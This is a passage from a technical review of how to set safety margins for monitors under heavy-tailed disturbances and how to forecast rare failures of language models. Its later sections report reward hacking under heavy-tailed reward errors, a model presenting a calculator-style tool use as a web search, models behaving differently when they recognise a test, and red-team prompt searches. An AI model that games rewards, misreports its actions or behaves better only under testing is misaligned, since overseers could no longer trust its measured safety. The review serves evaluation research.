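Van Parys and Zwart, whose paper first appeared in 2025, assume nothing about how heavy the tail is. They consider a quantity that is never negative but may have a heavy tail, such as revenue, and look for an estimate of its mean that is unlikely to be too high. For example, a company might give an agent a prepaid budget to search for security flaws. Most runs find nothing and a few find something extremely valuable, but the company can't lose more than the budget.

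With a Wasserstein ball of order 1, the estimate here is the average of the log minus δ, or zero if that is negative. One lucky run can make the estimate far too high. The probability of such an error falls only in proportion to N^(1 − γ), so with γ = 3, ten times as much data makes the probability 100 times smaller. Van Parys and Zwart prove that balls based on other convex transport costs do no better if the radius is fixed.

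They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of a transport cost. If Q gives probability qᵢ to the i-th logged value, and all the values differ, the condition for membership in the set is

(1/N) Σᵢ ln(1/(N·qᵢ)) ≤ r.

The estimate is the lowest mean of any distribution in this set. The set just includes the distribution that reduces the probability of one huge value from 1/N to e^(−rN)/N, moves the removed probability to the value zero and leaves everything else unchanged. A single huge value therefore has almost no effect on the estimate. The probability of overestimating the mean then falls roughly like e^(−rN) for any tail index.

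Truncating large values can also give a safe estimate, but unlike the divergence method, it requires the user to know a bound on one of the moments. Van Parys and Zwart also prove that the divergence method is essentially the least conservative method with its guarantee. Any other estimator that is equally safe for every distribution will, with high probability in large samples, be no higher than a divergence estimate with a slightly smaller radius.

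The remaining assumption is that the quantity is bounded in the harmful direction. The company's losses are bounded because the account is prepaid. For the designer of a monitor, the damage itself often has the heavy tail. Distributions in the set above can put a little probability on any value, so if damage has no upper limit, the worst average in the set is infinite. Van Parys and Zwart expect that handling heavy tails in both directions would require at least an assumption such as a finite moment of some order above 1.

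### Learning the centre and the radius

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) keeps the Wasserstein ball but centres it on a model's predicted distribution instead of the log. A second model estimates the radius from information such as sample size and recent volatility. The guarantee of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn still holds, by the same proof, if the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − κ. When the predicted distribution is closer to the true one than the log is, a smaller radius is enough.

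The difficulty is showing that the radius is large enough. Guo calibrates it with a version of conformal prediction. In outline, a team would measure how far each past prediction was from the distribution that followed, then use the ranks of these errors to set the next radius. This doesn't assume light tails, although the distances are finite only if the distributions have finite means. The periods must be exchangeable, and each counts as only one example, so 95% confidence requires at least 19 periods. The team also has only a sample from each past period's true distribution.

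Guo tested the approach on stock-ordering problems, simulated portfolios and real financial data. Calibration was reliable in controlled settings, but the learned balls were not consistently smaller and did not consistently improve decisions. Exchangeability also fails easily in financial data. If a team splits a time series at random, information from later periods leaks into the calibration and invalidates the guarantee. Keeping the periods in order prevents the leak, but it doesn't make next year exchangeable with the past.

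## What each set of distributions charges for rare events

An ambiguity set large enough to contain the true distribution usually contains worse ones too, and the designer has to add enough margin to protect against all of them. Making failures rarer requires a wider margin even with a single known distribution, especially if its tail is heavy. With a set of distributions, the increase can be far larger, even if the set is small.

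### Shifting the worst cases

In a Wasserstein ball of order p and radius δ, an imagined opponent can move probability as long as the total cost stays within the transport budget δ^p. Suppose the opponent wants to raise the tail average at level β. One plan is to add the same amount c to every disturbance in the worst fraction β and leave the others alone. This uses β·c^p of the budget, so c can be as large as δ/β^(1/p), and the tail average rises by c. If C is the tail average under the central distribution, the new value is

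C + δ/β^(1/p).

No other plan does better. After any set of moves, consider the cases that make up the new worst fraction β. Their average before the moves was at most C, because C is the highest average that any fraction β of cases can have. If the opponent used the whole budget on these cases, the mean of (distance moved)^p among them would be δ^p/β, so their mean distance is at most the p-th root of that, δ/β^(1/p). The argument assumes that C is finite and that disturbances have no upper limit.

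Deo uses this formula to show how quickly the added term grows as β falls. The term is the same for every central distribution, so it matters most when C is small, as it is under a light tail. For a ball of order 2 with a radius of 0.1 points, the added term is 3.2 points at β = 0.001 and 100 points at β = 0.000001. For an exponential distribution with a mean of one point, it raises the tail average from 7.9 to 11.1 points at β = 0.001 and from 14.8 to 114.8 points at β = 0.000001. For a Pareto distribution with γ = 3 and x₀ = 1 point, it raises the tail average from 15 to 18.2 points and from 150 to 250 points at the same two levels.

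As β falls, the added term grows like a power of 1/β. C grows more slowly, like a logarithm of 1/β under the exponential tail and like a smaller power of 1/β under a power law with γ above p. Deo proves that the logarithm of the worst tail average, divided by the logarithm of C, approaches γ/p, so in the Pareto example the worst tail average grows roughly like C^1.5.

For p above 1, Deo also shows that the constant shift is the only worst distribution at a given β. It has the same tail index as the centre, so the opponent can do this damage without a heavier tail. But the ball also contains heavier-tailed distributions, and according to Deo and Murthy, it always includes power laws with an index just above p. The opponent can mix in such a distribution with a tiny weight at very little transport cost.

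Chance constraints have the same problem, because shifting the worst fraction α also raises the (1 − α) quantile by δ/α^(1/p). Lowering the allowed failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million therefore makes this added term 1,000 times as large with a ball of order 1, and about 32 times as large with a ball of order 2.

If disturbances have an upper limit, the required margin stops growing once it reaches that limit. For a monitor with scores between 0 and 1, this happens early. In a ball of order 1 with a radius of 0.01, the opponent can move the worst 1% of disturbances to the largest possible fall in the score. For any target below 1%, the designer then needs a margin as large as that fall, which is the same margin they would need with no data.

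A designer could avoid this by choosing a smaller radius for rarer failures, but how fast the radius should shrink depends on the tail. With a ball of order 2, keeping the added term proportional to C would require a radius proportional to β^(1/6) in the Pareto example and roughly proportional to √β in the exponential example.

### Changing the odds

A divergence ball limits how much the opponent can change the probability of each outcome, instead of how far probability can move. Let P be the central distribution, Q another distribution, and L the ratio of an outcome's probability under Q to its probability under P (or the ratio of densities, for a continuous quantity). The ball contains every Q for which

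E_P[φ(L)] ≤ δ,

where φ is a convex function that is zero at L = 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses φ(L) = L ln L − L + 1, and the chi-squared divergence used here has φ(L) = (L − 1)²/2. In both cases, Q can't give any probability to outcomes that are impossible under P. A ball around a log of disturbances therefore contains nothing larger than the largest entry, so a designer who cares about the tail has to centre the ball on a fitted distribution. (The set that Van Parys and Zwart used takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction, which does allow new values.)

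The choice of φ makes little difference for ordinary averages. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (Ma, Leung and colleagues, 2020) shows that for small radii, the worst average differs from the central one by about √(2δ × variance) for any smooth φ with second derivative 1 at L = 1. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this approximation requires the quantity being averaged to have an exponentially bounded tail.

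Without that condition, the worst average can be infinite. Let P be a Pareto distribution with γ above 1 and x₀ = 1, so its mean is finite, and let R be a Pareto distribution with index 1, whose mean is infinite. The ratio of their densities is x^(γ−1)/γ, which grows without limit. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence of R from P is the average of the logarithm of this ratio under R, and ln x has an average of 1 under R. The divergence is therefore

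γ − 1 − ln γ,

or 0.90 for γ = 3. Now let Q be a mixture that follows R with probability ε and P otherwise. Its divergence from P is at most 0.90ε, because the divergence is convex, so ε = 0.001 is enough to bring Q inside a ball of radius 0.001. Its mean is still infinite.

A smaller radius therefore only reduces the weight of the heavy tail. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) proves more generally that, for a broad class of divergences, small balls contain the same kinds of tail as large ones. It also shows that a Kullback–Leibler ball around a lognormal distribution contains distributions with infinite mean, although a lognormal tail is lighter than any power law. Every distribution in a ball around an exponential has a finite mean, but the ball still contains power-law tails with any index above 1.

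The same weakness affects AI training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to score highly on a reward learned from people's judgments, often with a Kullback–Leibler penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose errors in the reward have a power-law tail, so that an error above t has probability t^(−γ). If training raises that probability to 1/√t, the expected error rises by roughly √t, while the penalty is roughly proportional to (ln t)/√t. As t grows, the expected error therefore grows without bound while the penalty goes to zero. With an exponential tail, the penalty is also roughly proportional to √t, so it grows at about the same rate as the expected error.

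*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, some models can obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues also measure the tails of existing reward models and find them consistent with light-tailed errors, but warn that future sources of reward might have heavy-tailed errors.

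### Divergences that grow faster

A chance constraint over a divergence ball has a simple form when there is only one margin. Suppose the failure probability is α₀ under P. To raise the failure rate to α, the opponent does best by multiplying the probability of every failure by the same factor, L = α/α₀. The designer has to choose a margin that makes α₀ so small that the opponent would have to leave the ball to push the failure rate above α.

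Under this plan, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the central distribution is about α(ln L − 1), so a radius of δ lets L be as large as about e^(1 + δ/α). If δ = 0.1 and the target is one failure in 1,000, the exponent is 101. The margin must be about 16 times as large as without ambiguity if the central distribution is exponential, and about 400 trillion times as large if it is Pareto with γ = 3.

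The chi-squared divergence grows much faster with L, so the opponent cannot multiply the probabilities of rare events by such large factors. With the same target and radius, α₀ has to be about one in 200,000. The margin grows by a factor of 1.8 for the exponential centre and 5.9 for the Pareto centre. Because α₀ is roughly proportional to α², the exponential factor approaches 2 as the target falls, while the Pareto factor keeps growing.

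A chi-squared ball around a power law P with index γ still contains distributions with heavier tails, but not arbitrarily heavy ones. A power law with index γ′ has a density ratio to P proportional to x^(γ−γ′). The square of this ratio has a finite mean under P only if 2(γ − γ′) is below γ, so γ′ must be above γ/2. A ball around a Pareto distribution with γ = 3 therefore contains power laws with any index above 1.5. If γ is below 2, the ball contains distributions with infinite mean.

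When φ grows like L^k, the corresponding limit is (1 − 1/k)γ, so a larger k excludes more heavy tails. An exponentially growing φ, such as e^(L−1) − L, excludes every power law with an index below γ. With the same target and radius as before, this φ multiplies the margin by 1.3 for the exponential centre and 2.0 for the Pareto centre.

Kruse and colleagues object that polynomial divergences exclude too much for some central distributions. A ball defined by such a divergence around a normal or lognormal distribution allows tails no heavier than those of the same family with a slightly larger variance. For lognormal and similar centres, they propose intermediate divergences that admit heavier tails while keeping the worst-case average finite.

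### Fixing moments or marginals

Some sets have no central distribution. A moment set contains every distribution with a given mean and a given measure of spread, such as the variance. If the mean is zero and the standard deviation is σ, the opponent can put probability α at

σ√((1 − α)/α)

and the rest just below zero. The designer needs a margin of 32σ for one failure in 1,000 and 1,000σ for one in a million. A normal distribution would require only 3.1σ and 4.8σ. Deo and Murthy prove that fixing a higher moment, of order p, reduces the growth rate only to about α^(−1/p), the same as in a Wasserstein ball of order p.

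A set with fixed marginals contains every joint distribution in which each quantity has a known distribution of its own. For example, the designer of a panel of 100 checks would know how often each check makes an error of a given size, but not whether the errors happen together. This is common with AI judges.

Suppose all the errors have the same distribution. Whatever their dependence, the tail average of the panel's average error is at most the tail average of a single error, so a margin equal to the latter is always enough. If all the checks make the same error, the designer needs a margin of at least the quantile of a single error. The unknown dependence therefore adds at most 14% to that quantile at α = 0.001 with exponential errors, and at most 50% at any α with Pareto errors and γ = 3. Deo and Murthy's result that misjudging dependence worsens the result by at most a constant factor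 also applies in larger problems. Estimating the marginals also avoids the dimension problem.

The following table gives the growth of the margin for one constraint as α falls, with constant factors left out.

| Set | Margin, exponential centre | Margin, power-law centre with index γ | Power laws in the set, power-law centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known distribution | ln(1/α) | α^(−1/γ) | index γ only |
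| Wasserstein, order p below γ | α^(−1/p) | α^(−1/p) | any index above p |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1/α | e^(δ/(γα)) | any index above 0 |
| Chi-squared | ln(1/α) | α^(−2/γ) | any index above γ/2 |
| Exponentially growing divergence | ln(1/α) | (ln(1/α)/α)^(1/γ) | none below γ |
| Mean and p-th moment | α^(−1/p) (no centre) | α^(−1/p) (no centre) | any index above p |
| Fixed marginals | ln(1/α) | α^(−1/γ) | none heavier than the marginals |

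### The price in a supply network

Deo and Murthy measured these effects in a simulated network with five factories and 50 distribution centres. The planner had to find the cheapest capacities and deliveries that met demand with a given probability. They compared the cost under divergence balls with the cost when the planner knew the distribution.

With light-tailed demand, a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.1 raised the cost by 33% when the required reliability was 95%, and by 120% when it was 99.2%. With heavy-tailed demand, the increases were 235% and 9,067%, so the plan for 99.2% reliability cost about 92 times as much as necessary. Even 99.2% is not an extreme requirement, since it allows eight failures in 1,000. (The paper's text gives this reliability level as 120%, but the values in parentheses show that this is a misprint.)

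The light-tailed version had one joint constraint for all 50 centres, while the heavy-tailed version had a separate constraint for each, so the contrast is not due to the tails alone. But the other divergences behaved as the theory predicts in both versions. Costs under the chi-squared ball grew at the normal rate with light tails and faster with heavy tails. With an exponentially growing divergence, costs stayed at the same order of magnitude as the optimum at every reliability level tested.

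### Centring the set on the estimated tail

Deo combines an exponentially growing divergence with a centre fitted to the tail. The centre follows the log up to a high quantile, with enough disturbances above it for a reliable estimate. Beyond that quantile, it follows a power law whose index is estimated from the largest disturbances. If the data provide too little evidence for a power law, the method uses a lighter, Weibull-type tail.

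Deo calls the result rate-preserving. Suppose the logged disturbances are independent draws from the true distribution, the tail is regular, and the estimated index converges to the true one. Then the worst tail average grows at essentially the same rate as the true one, even at levels β too small to appear in the log. This holds for any fixed radius, so the designer doesn't have to shrink the radius as β falls. The ratio of the two tail averages approaches 1 for light tails, but for heavy tails only the ratio of their logarithms does. The heavy-tail result is weaker because an estimate that was always twice the true value would also satisfy it.

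In simulations with 500 draws, the method's estimate was at least as high as the true tail average in more than 95% of repetitions, for both a heavy-tailed and a light-tailed distribution. When Deo contaminated the heavy-tailed data with 10% lognormal values, this share fell to between 87% and 93%. For a Wasserstein ball of order 1 around the log, the share was only 60% to 70%. The ball's worst tail average grows very quickly as β falls, but at the levels tested its radius was too small to make up for what the log lacked.

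In 26 of 30 overlapping samples from a dataset of Danish fire insurance claims, the method did not underestimate the benchmark, and in all 26 it was less conservative than a chi-squared ball.

The design deliberately excludes distributions with heavier tails than the centre, however, so it gives up some protection and depends heavily on the choice of centre. In another of Deo's examples, the true distribution had a tail index of 3. At β = 0.01, a chi-squared ball around a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance gave only 0.3 times the true tail average. The new method's centre was also too light, because the simulated tail approaches a pure power law slowly. The centre alone would have given about 0.63 times the true value, but the ambiguity set raised the estimate to 1.1 times.

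It can do so only up to a point. Suppose a designer knows the level u that 1% of disturbances exceed, and extrapolates beyond u with an index of γ = 3 when the true index is 2. Suppose also that the set defined by the exponentially growing divergence has a radius of 0.1.

At a target of one failure in 1,000, the correct margin is 3.2u. The centre alone gives 2.2u, and the ball raises this to 4.2u, which is enough. At one in a million, the correct margin is 100u, but the centre gives 22u and the ball raises this only to 53u. The monitor then fails about 3.5 times as often as its target allows, compared with 22 times using the centre alone. The ball therefore doesn't guarantee that the monitor meets its target, and the gap widens as the target falls.

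A chi-squared ball with the same centre and radius would cover the error at both targets, because it includes power laws with an index of 2. At one in a million, however, its margin would be about 1,260u. The extra margin, which Deo treats as excess inflation, therefore also protects against a tail estimate that is too light. Removing it makes sense only if the designer has good reason to trust the estimate. Using an index below the best estimate would restore some protection with a smaller margin than the ball's, but someone still has to decide how far below is enough.

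### Bounding the bulk and the tail separately

Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, divide the problem into two parts. They assume that an unknown fraction of cases in deployment comes from an arbitrary distribution, which could represent a new kind of input or an attack. If losses have no upper limit, the worst expected loss is then infinite, however small the fraction. Chen and colleagues therefore learn a bounded region, the bulk, that contains most of the training distribution, and let the opponent place a fraction ε of the probability anywhere inside it. The opponent's best choice is the point with the largest loss, so the worst expected loss is

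(1 − ε) × (average loss in the bulk under the central distribution) + ε × (largest loss in the bulk).

To find the bulk, they use half of the data to define a measure of how unusual a case is, and the other half to choose a cutoff. For m held-out cases, the smallest share η outside the bulk that they can certify with confidence 1 − κ is

η = √(ln(2/κ)/(2m)).

This assumes independent draws from the training distribution, but nothing about its tail. Certifying with 95% confidence that at most 5% of cases lie outside the bulk takes 738 held-out cases, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 1.8 million. Setting the cutoff at the most unusual of 3,000 held-out cases would also certify the 0.1% limit, but under a heavy tail the bulk could then be very large, and so could the largest loss inside it.

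Losses outside the bulk need a separate bound. For any s above 1, their contribution to the expected loss is at most

(E[loss^s])^(1/s) × (probability outside the bulk)^(1 − 1/s),

where both factors refer to deployment. If the root-mean-square loss is $1,000 and 5% of cases fall outside, the contribution is at most $224. With a heavier tail, the designer may have to use a smaller s. At s = 1.1, having only 5% of cases outside the bulk reduces the first factor by just 24%.

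If the designer's estimate of the tail is too light, the certificate for the bulk remains valid, but the number used for the first factor is too low. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neither this factor nor the true fraction of contaminated cases is generally observable from training data. The separate bound makes the assumption about the tail easier for others to examine. However, their method chooses the decision that minimizes the worst loss inside the bulk and leaves out the tail term, so the choice ignores how large the losses outside the bulk might be.

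Chen and colleagues tested their method on ordering stock for five products with heavy-tailed demand. When sudden surges in demand made up 10% or 20% of the test cases, the method achieved the best balance between average cost and variability. Without surges, it could be too cautious when ε was large, although its best setting performed about as well as the best alternatives. The surges followed a normal distribution with a shifted mean, and the central model came from the same heavy-tailed family as the training data. The test therefore shows that the method can handle a new cluster of cases, but not that it can handle a tail the designer has underestimated.

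If all of a monitor's misses do the same damage, the tail term is simpler because no loss is larger than one miss. Disturbances outside the bulk can then add at most their own probability to the miss rate, however heavy the tail. This also means that with 738 held-out cases and no contamination, the bound can't certify a miss rate below 5%, even if the monitor catches everything inside the bulk.

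## The fourth view: measure the tail and extrapolate

The designer of an ambiguity set still has to supply something the log doesn't contain, such as a radius or a limit on the losses outside the bulk. Some researchers would rather measure how the worst cases grow with sample size and extrapolate to the size of the deployment.

Their main argument is that AI systems handle far more inputs in use than in any test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chat model that is likely to answer about one prompt in 100 million when it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably include none of these, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about 100. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in use.

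A test without failures can still contain information about them, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may answer the same request differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply. A request that the model refuses in a test may therefore have a failure probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion, and a trend in these probabilities can be visible before the first failure.

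### Three shapes for the largest value

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect such a trend. Take n independent draws from one distribution, and let S(x) be the probability that a draw exceeds x. The largest draw is at most x only if all n of them are, which has probability (1 − S(x))^n. Three examples show what happens as n grows:

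- For an exponential tail, set x = (ln n + t)/λ. The probability is (1 − e^(−t)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−e^(−t)).
- For a Pareto tail, set x = x₀·n^(1/γ)·t. The probability approaches exp(−t^(−γ)).
- For a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, set x = 1 − t/n. The probability approaches e^(−t).

Suppose the largest of n independent draws from one distribution, after shifting and rescaling, has a limiting distribution as n grows. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem shows that this limit, unless it is a single point, belongs to the Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull family. A forecaster therefore only has to find the right family and estimate a few parameters. But the theorem doesn't establish how large n must be for the limit to be a good approximation.

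In the Gumbel case, the far tail is approximately exponential over a limited range, so ln S(x) is roughly linear in x. For a power law, ln S(x) is linear in ln x. Suppose one disturbance in 100 exceeds 10 points and one in 1,000 exceeds 31.6 points. Extrapolating linearly in x gives a one-in-a-million level of about 96 points, while extrapolating linearly in ln x gives 1,000. If the designer sets the margin at 96 points and the tail is really a power law, the monitor will miss more than 100 times as often as intended.

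### From elicitation probabilities to a forecast

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this theory into a forecasting method at Anthropic. They start with a query's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that a random reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and spreads out values that would otherwise all be close to zero. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, and a probability of one half has a score of 0.4.

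The next step is to estimate how rare each high score is. Schwarzer and Niekum, who use the same method, assign the i-th highest of m scores an exceedance probability of i/(m + 1). Jones and colleagues then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores by least squares:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

In a deployment with n queries, the worst query should have a score that about one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

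Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and the forecast elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

For example, suppose the line from 1,000 test queries has a = −4.6 and b = −16.1. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the forecast score by 0.5.

| Number of queries | Forecast score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
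| 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1,000,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

No query in the test fails even once in 1,000 replies, but the worst query in a deployment 100 times as large would fail about once in 15 replies.

The method assumes that the scores are independent draws from one distribution, that the ten highest lie in the Gumbel-type tail, and that the line continues to the deployment size. Jones and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect a Gumbel tail, by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, but don't prove it.

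### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give one specific harmful answer. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. They call this the log-normal method because it makes −ln p log-normal.

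The average error on a base-10 logarithmic scale was 1.7 (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both results cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average (in logarithmic terms) to bring the overall average up to 1.7. But the probability of one exact sentence is often tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

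The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the baseline did so 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the new method is conservative. Its advantage was larger when estimating the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a given threshold. With 1,000 test queries, its average log error was 0.76, compared with 4.04 for the baseline. A normal distribution fitted to ordinary queries can have a small error in the level of the worst queries and an extremely large error in how often they occur.

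Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test. They sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key ingredient or technique. The average log error was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. In a third experiment, with multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, the average absolute error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

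In all these experiments, the deployment set was at most 1,000 times as large as the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales because the line on a logarithmic plot needs to be only slightly longer, but the method will work only if the line stays straight.

### Where the line can fail

Schwarzer and Niekum analyzed the forecast error, part of which is noise that no model can avoid. Even if the tail is exactly exponential, the best estimate of its scale from ten top scores is typically off by about a third. In the example above, this error alone could put the forecast for 100,000 queries anywhere from 2% to 14%. The standard way of assigning exceedance probabilities also tends to make the forecasts too high, which is consistent with the low share of underestimates.

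The tail may also bend away from the fitted line. The line overestimates the worst case if the tail is lighter than exponential on the chosen scale, and underestimates it if the tail is heavier. A larger test helps because its ten highest scores lie further into the tail. In Jones and colleagues' main experiment, increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average log error by 0.68.

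A more serious problem is that the test may contain no examples of the most dangerous kind of input. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses an unusual trick. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the model's response to the trick is unrelated to its other behaviour, a line fitted to the other scores cannot predict it. The forecast can then be far too low even if the testers sampled honestly from the deployment distribution.

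Schwarzer and Niekum found underestimates on real prompts too. They used 85,601 prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the median forecast was too low for each of the eleven models at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend between small and large models. A sample of 44 is small, and the errors would be smaller at a typical size. The direction of the error also depends on what the score measures. For some other scores on WildChat, such as the length of the reply, forecasts from 5,000 prompts tended to be too high, perhaps because those scores have an upper limit.

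The inputs can also change between the test and deployment. Jones and colleagues didn't test this, and they note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum simulated such a change with a game whose prompts are meant to extract a password from a model. When the test contained only the mildest family of prompts and deployment contained the other families, the typical error rose from a factor of about 60 to about 5,000. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

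They also prove that two distributions can be as close as one likes, in both Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance, and still have arbitrarily different worst cases at a large enough deployment size. This is also why guarantees over ambiguity sets become so conservative for rare events. So showing that new traffic is similar to old traffic on average does not justify the extrapolation.

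### Why searching for failures gives no rate

Red teams look for failures by writing hostile prompts or running programs that optimize them. This can find failures that random testing would never reach, but it doesn't show how common they are. A search that succeeds after 500 attempts may have found a prompt that one user in 1,000 will type or one that nobody will ever type by chance. The number of attempts depends on the search method, not on how often users write such prompts. That frequency hardly matters if an opponent can run the same search. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the optimizer may have got stuck or searched the wrong kind of input, as Jones and colleagues note.

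Importance sampling keeps the advantage of a search and recovers the rate. Let P(x) be the probability that the model under test gives reply x to a certain request, and let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. The tester draws replies from a more dangerous model, which gives x with probability R(x), and averages

h(x)·P(x)/R(x).

Each reply x appears with probability R(x), so R(x) cancels and the expected value of this average is the true probability of harm under P. This requires the dangerous model to be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can.

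For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the dangerous model does so half the time. In 500 replies from each, the tester would expect 0.05 harmful ones from the original and about 250 from the dangerous model, with an average weight of 0.0002.

Angell and colleagues create the dangerous model by steering. They calculate the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes. To keep the steered model similar to the original, they mix the two models' word probabilities and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

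Importance sampling can also have a heavy-tail problem. If the steered model rarely produces a certain kind of harmful reply that the original produces more often, the samples will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low. Occasionally one such reply will appear with a huge weight. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but the tester normally has only one. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 direct samples per request, which can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

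Their results show that a low estimate for one wording of a request is weak evidence about other wordings. They had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in eight million, but for one of the rewrites it was 28%.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

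Splitting is another way to estimate the probability of a rare event, and it can work without a dangerous model. The tester divides the event into stages that are each fairly common. If one reply in ten reaches the first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches the second, and one in ten of those reaches the third, the probability of reaching the third is one in 1,000. After each stage, the tester keeps the most severe cases and makes random variations of them that are at least as severe, so the next stage starts with a full sample.

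*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to models that can be reached only by sending prompts. It estimates how often replies run to at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last sample reached 20,000. Each level contributes a factor of 0.1, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 replies, and direct sampling of that many would have found only about one reply that long. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

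These rates are for strings of 40 tokens that a formula selects at random with the help of a small language model, not for prompts in ordinary use. Using a different small model changed the estimates by up to a factor of 100, and for one version of Nvidia's Nemotron the estimate fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as controlled reference measures, which are useful for comparing models on the same prompts. They checked the method against direct sampling only for events common enough for direct sampling to find.

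Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested much rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used very small models so that they could check estimates against the true probabilities, and estimated how often each model would choose a particular token. Importance sampling over prompts often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. An older method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method, which applies splitting to the activations, was less biased, but its accuracy depends on a fitted model of how those activations vary.

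Splitting generally did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the older method could do better when underestimates counted much more. For a safety case, the worst result is an estimate of zero from a failed search, because it makes the system look safe.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can also make test inputs more like deployment inputs by taking them from recent traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations with the current model, removes one randomly chosen reply and everything after it, and has the candidate model write a new reply. Another model then counts how many of the new replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 deployments between August 2025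 and March 2026, and compared the forecast rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, compared with 7 for a standard set of difficult prompts. The median error was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to predict.

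The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own later traffic. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. The change in conversations alone would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5.

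This is good evidence that ordinary traffic changes slowly enough to make forecasts from one model to the next. It doesn't cover a model with important new abilities, which people might use in new ways. Older data made the forecasts worse. With WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic.

Using real conversations also helps because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests. If a model behaves better in tests, the tail measured there could be lighter than the tail in real use, however many samples the tester takes.

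Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools that read and change files or services. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls, another model could identify the real version only about half the time, no better than guessing.

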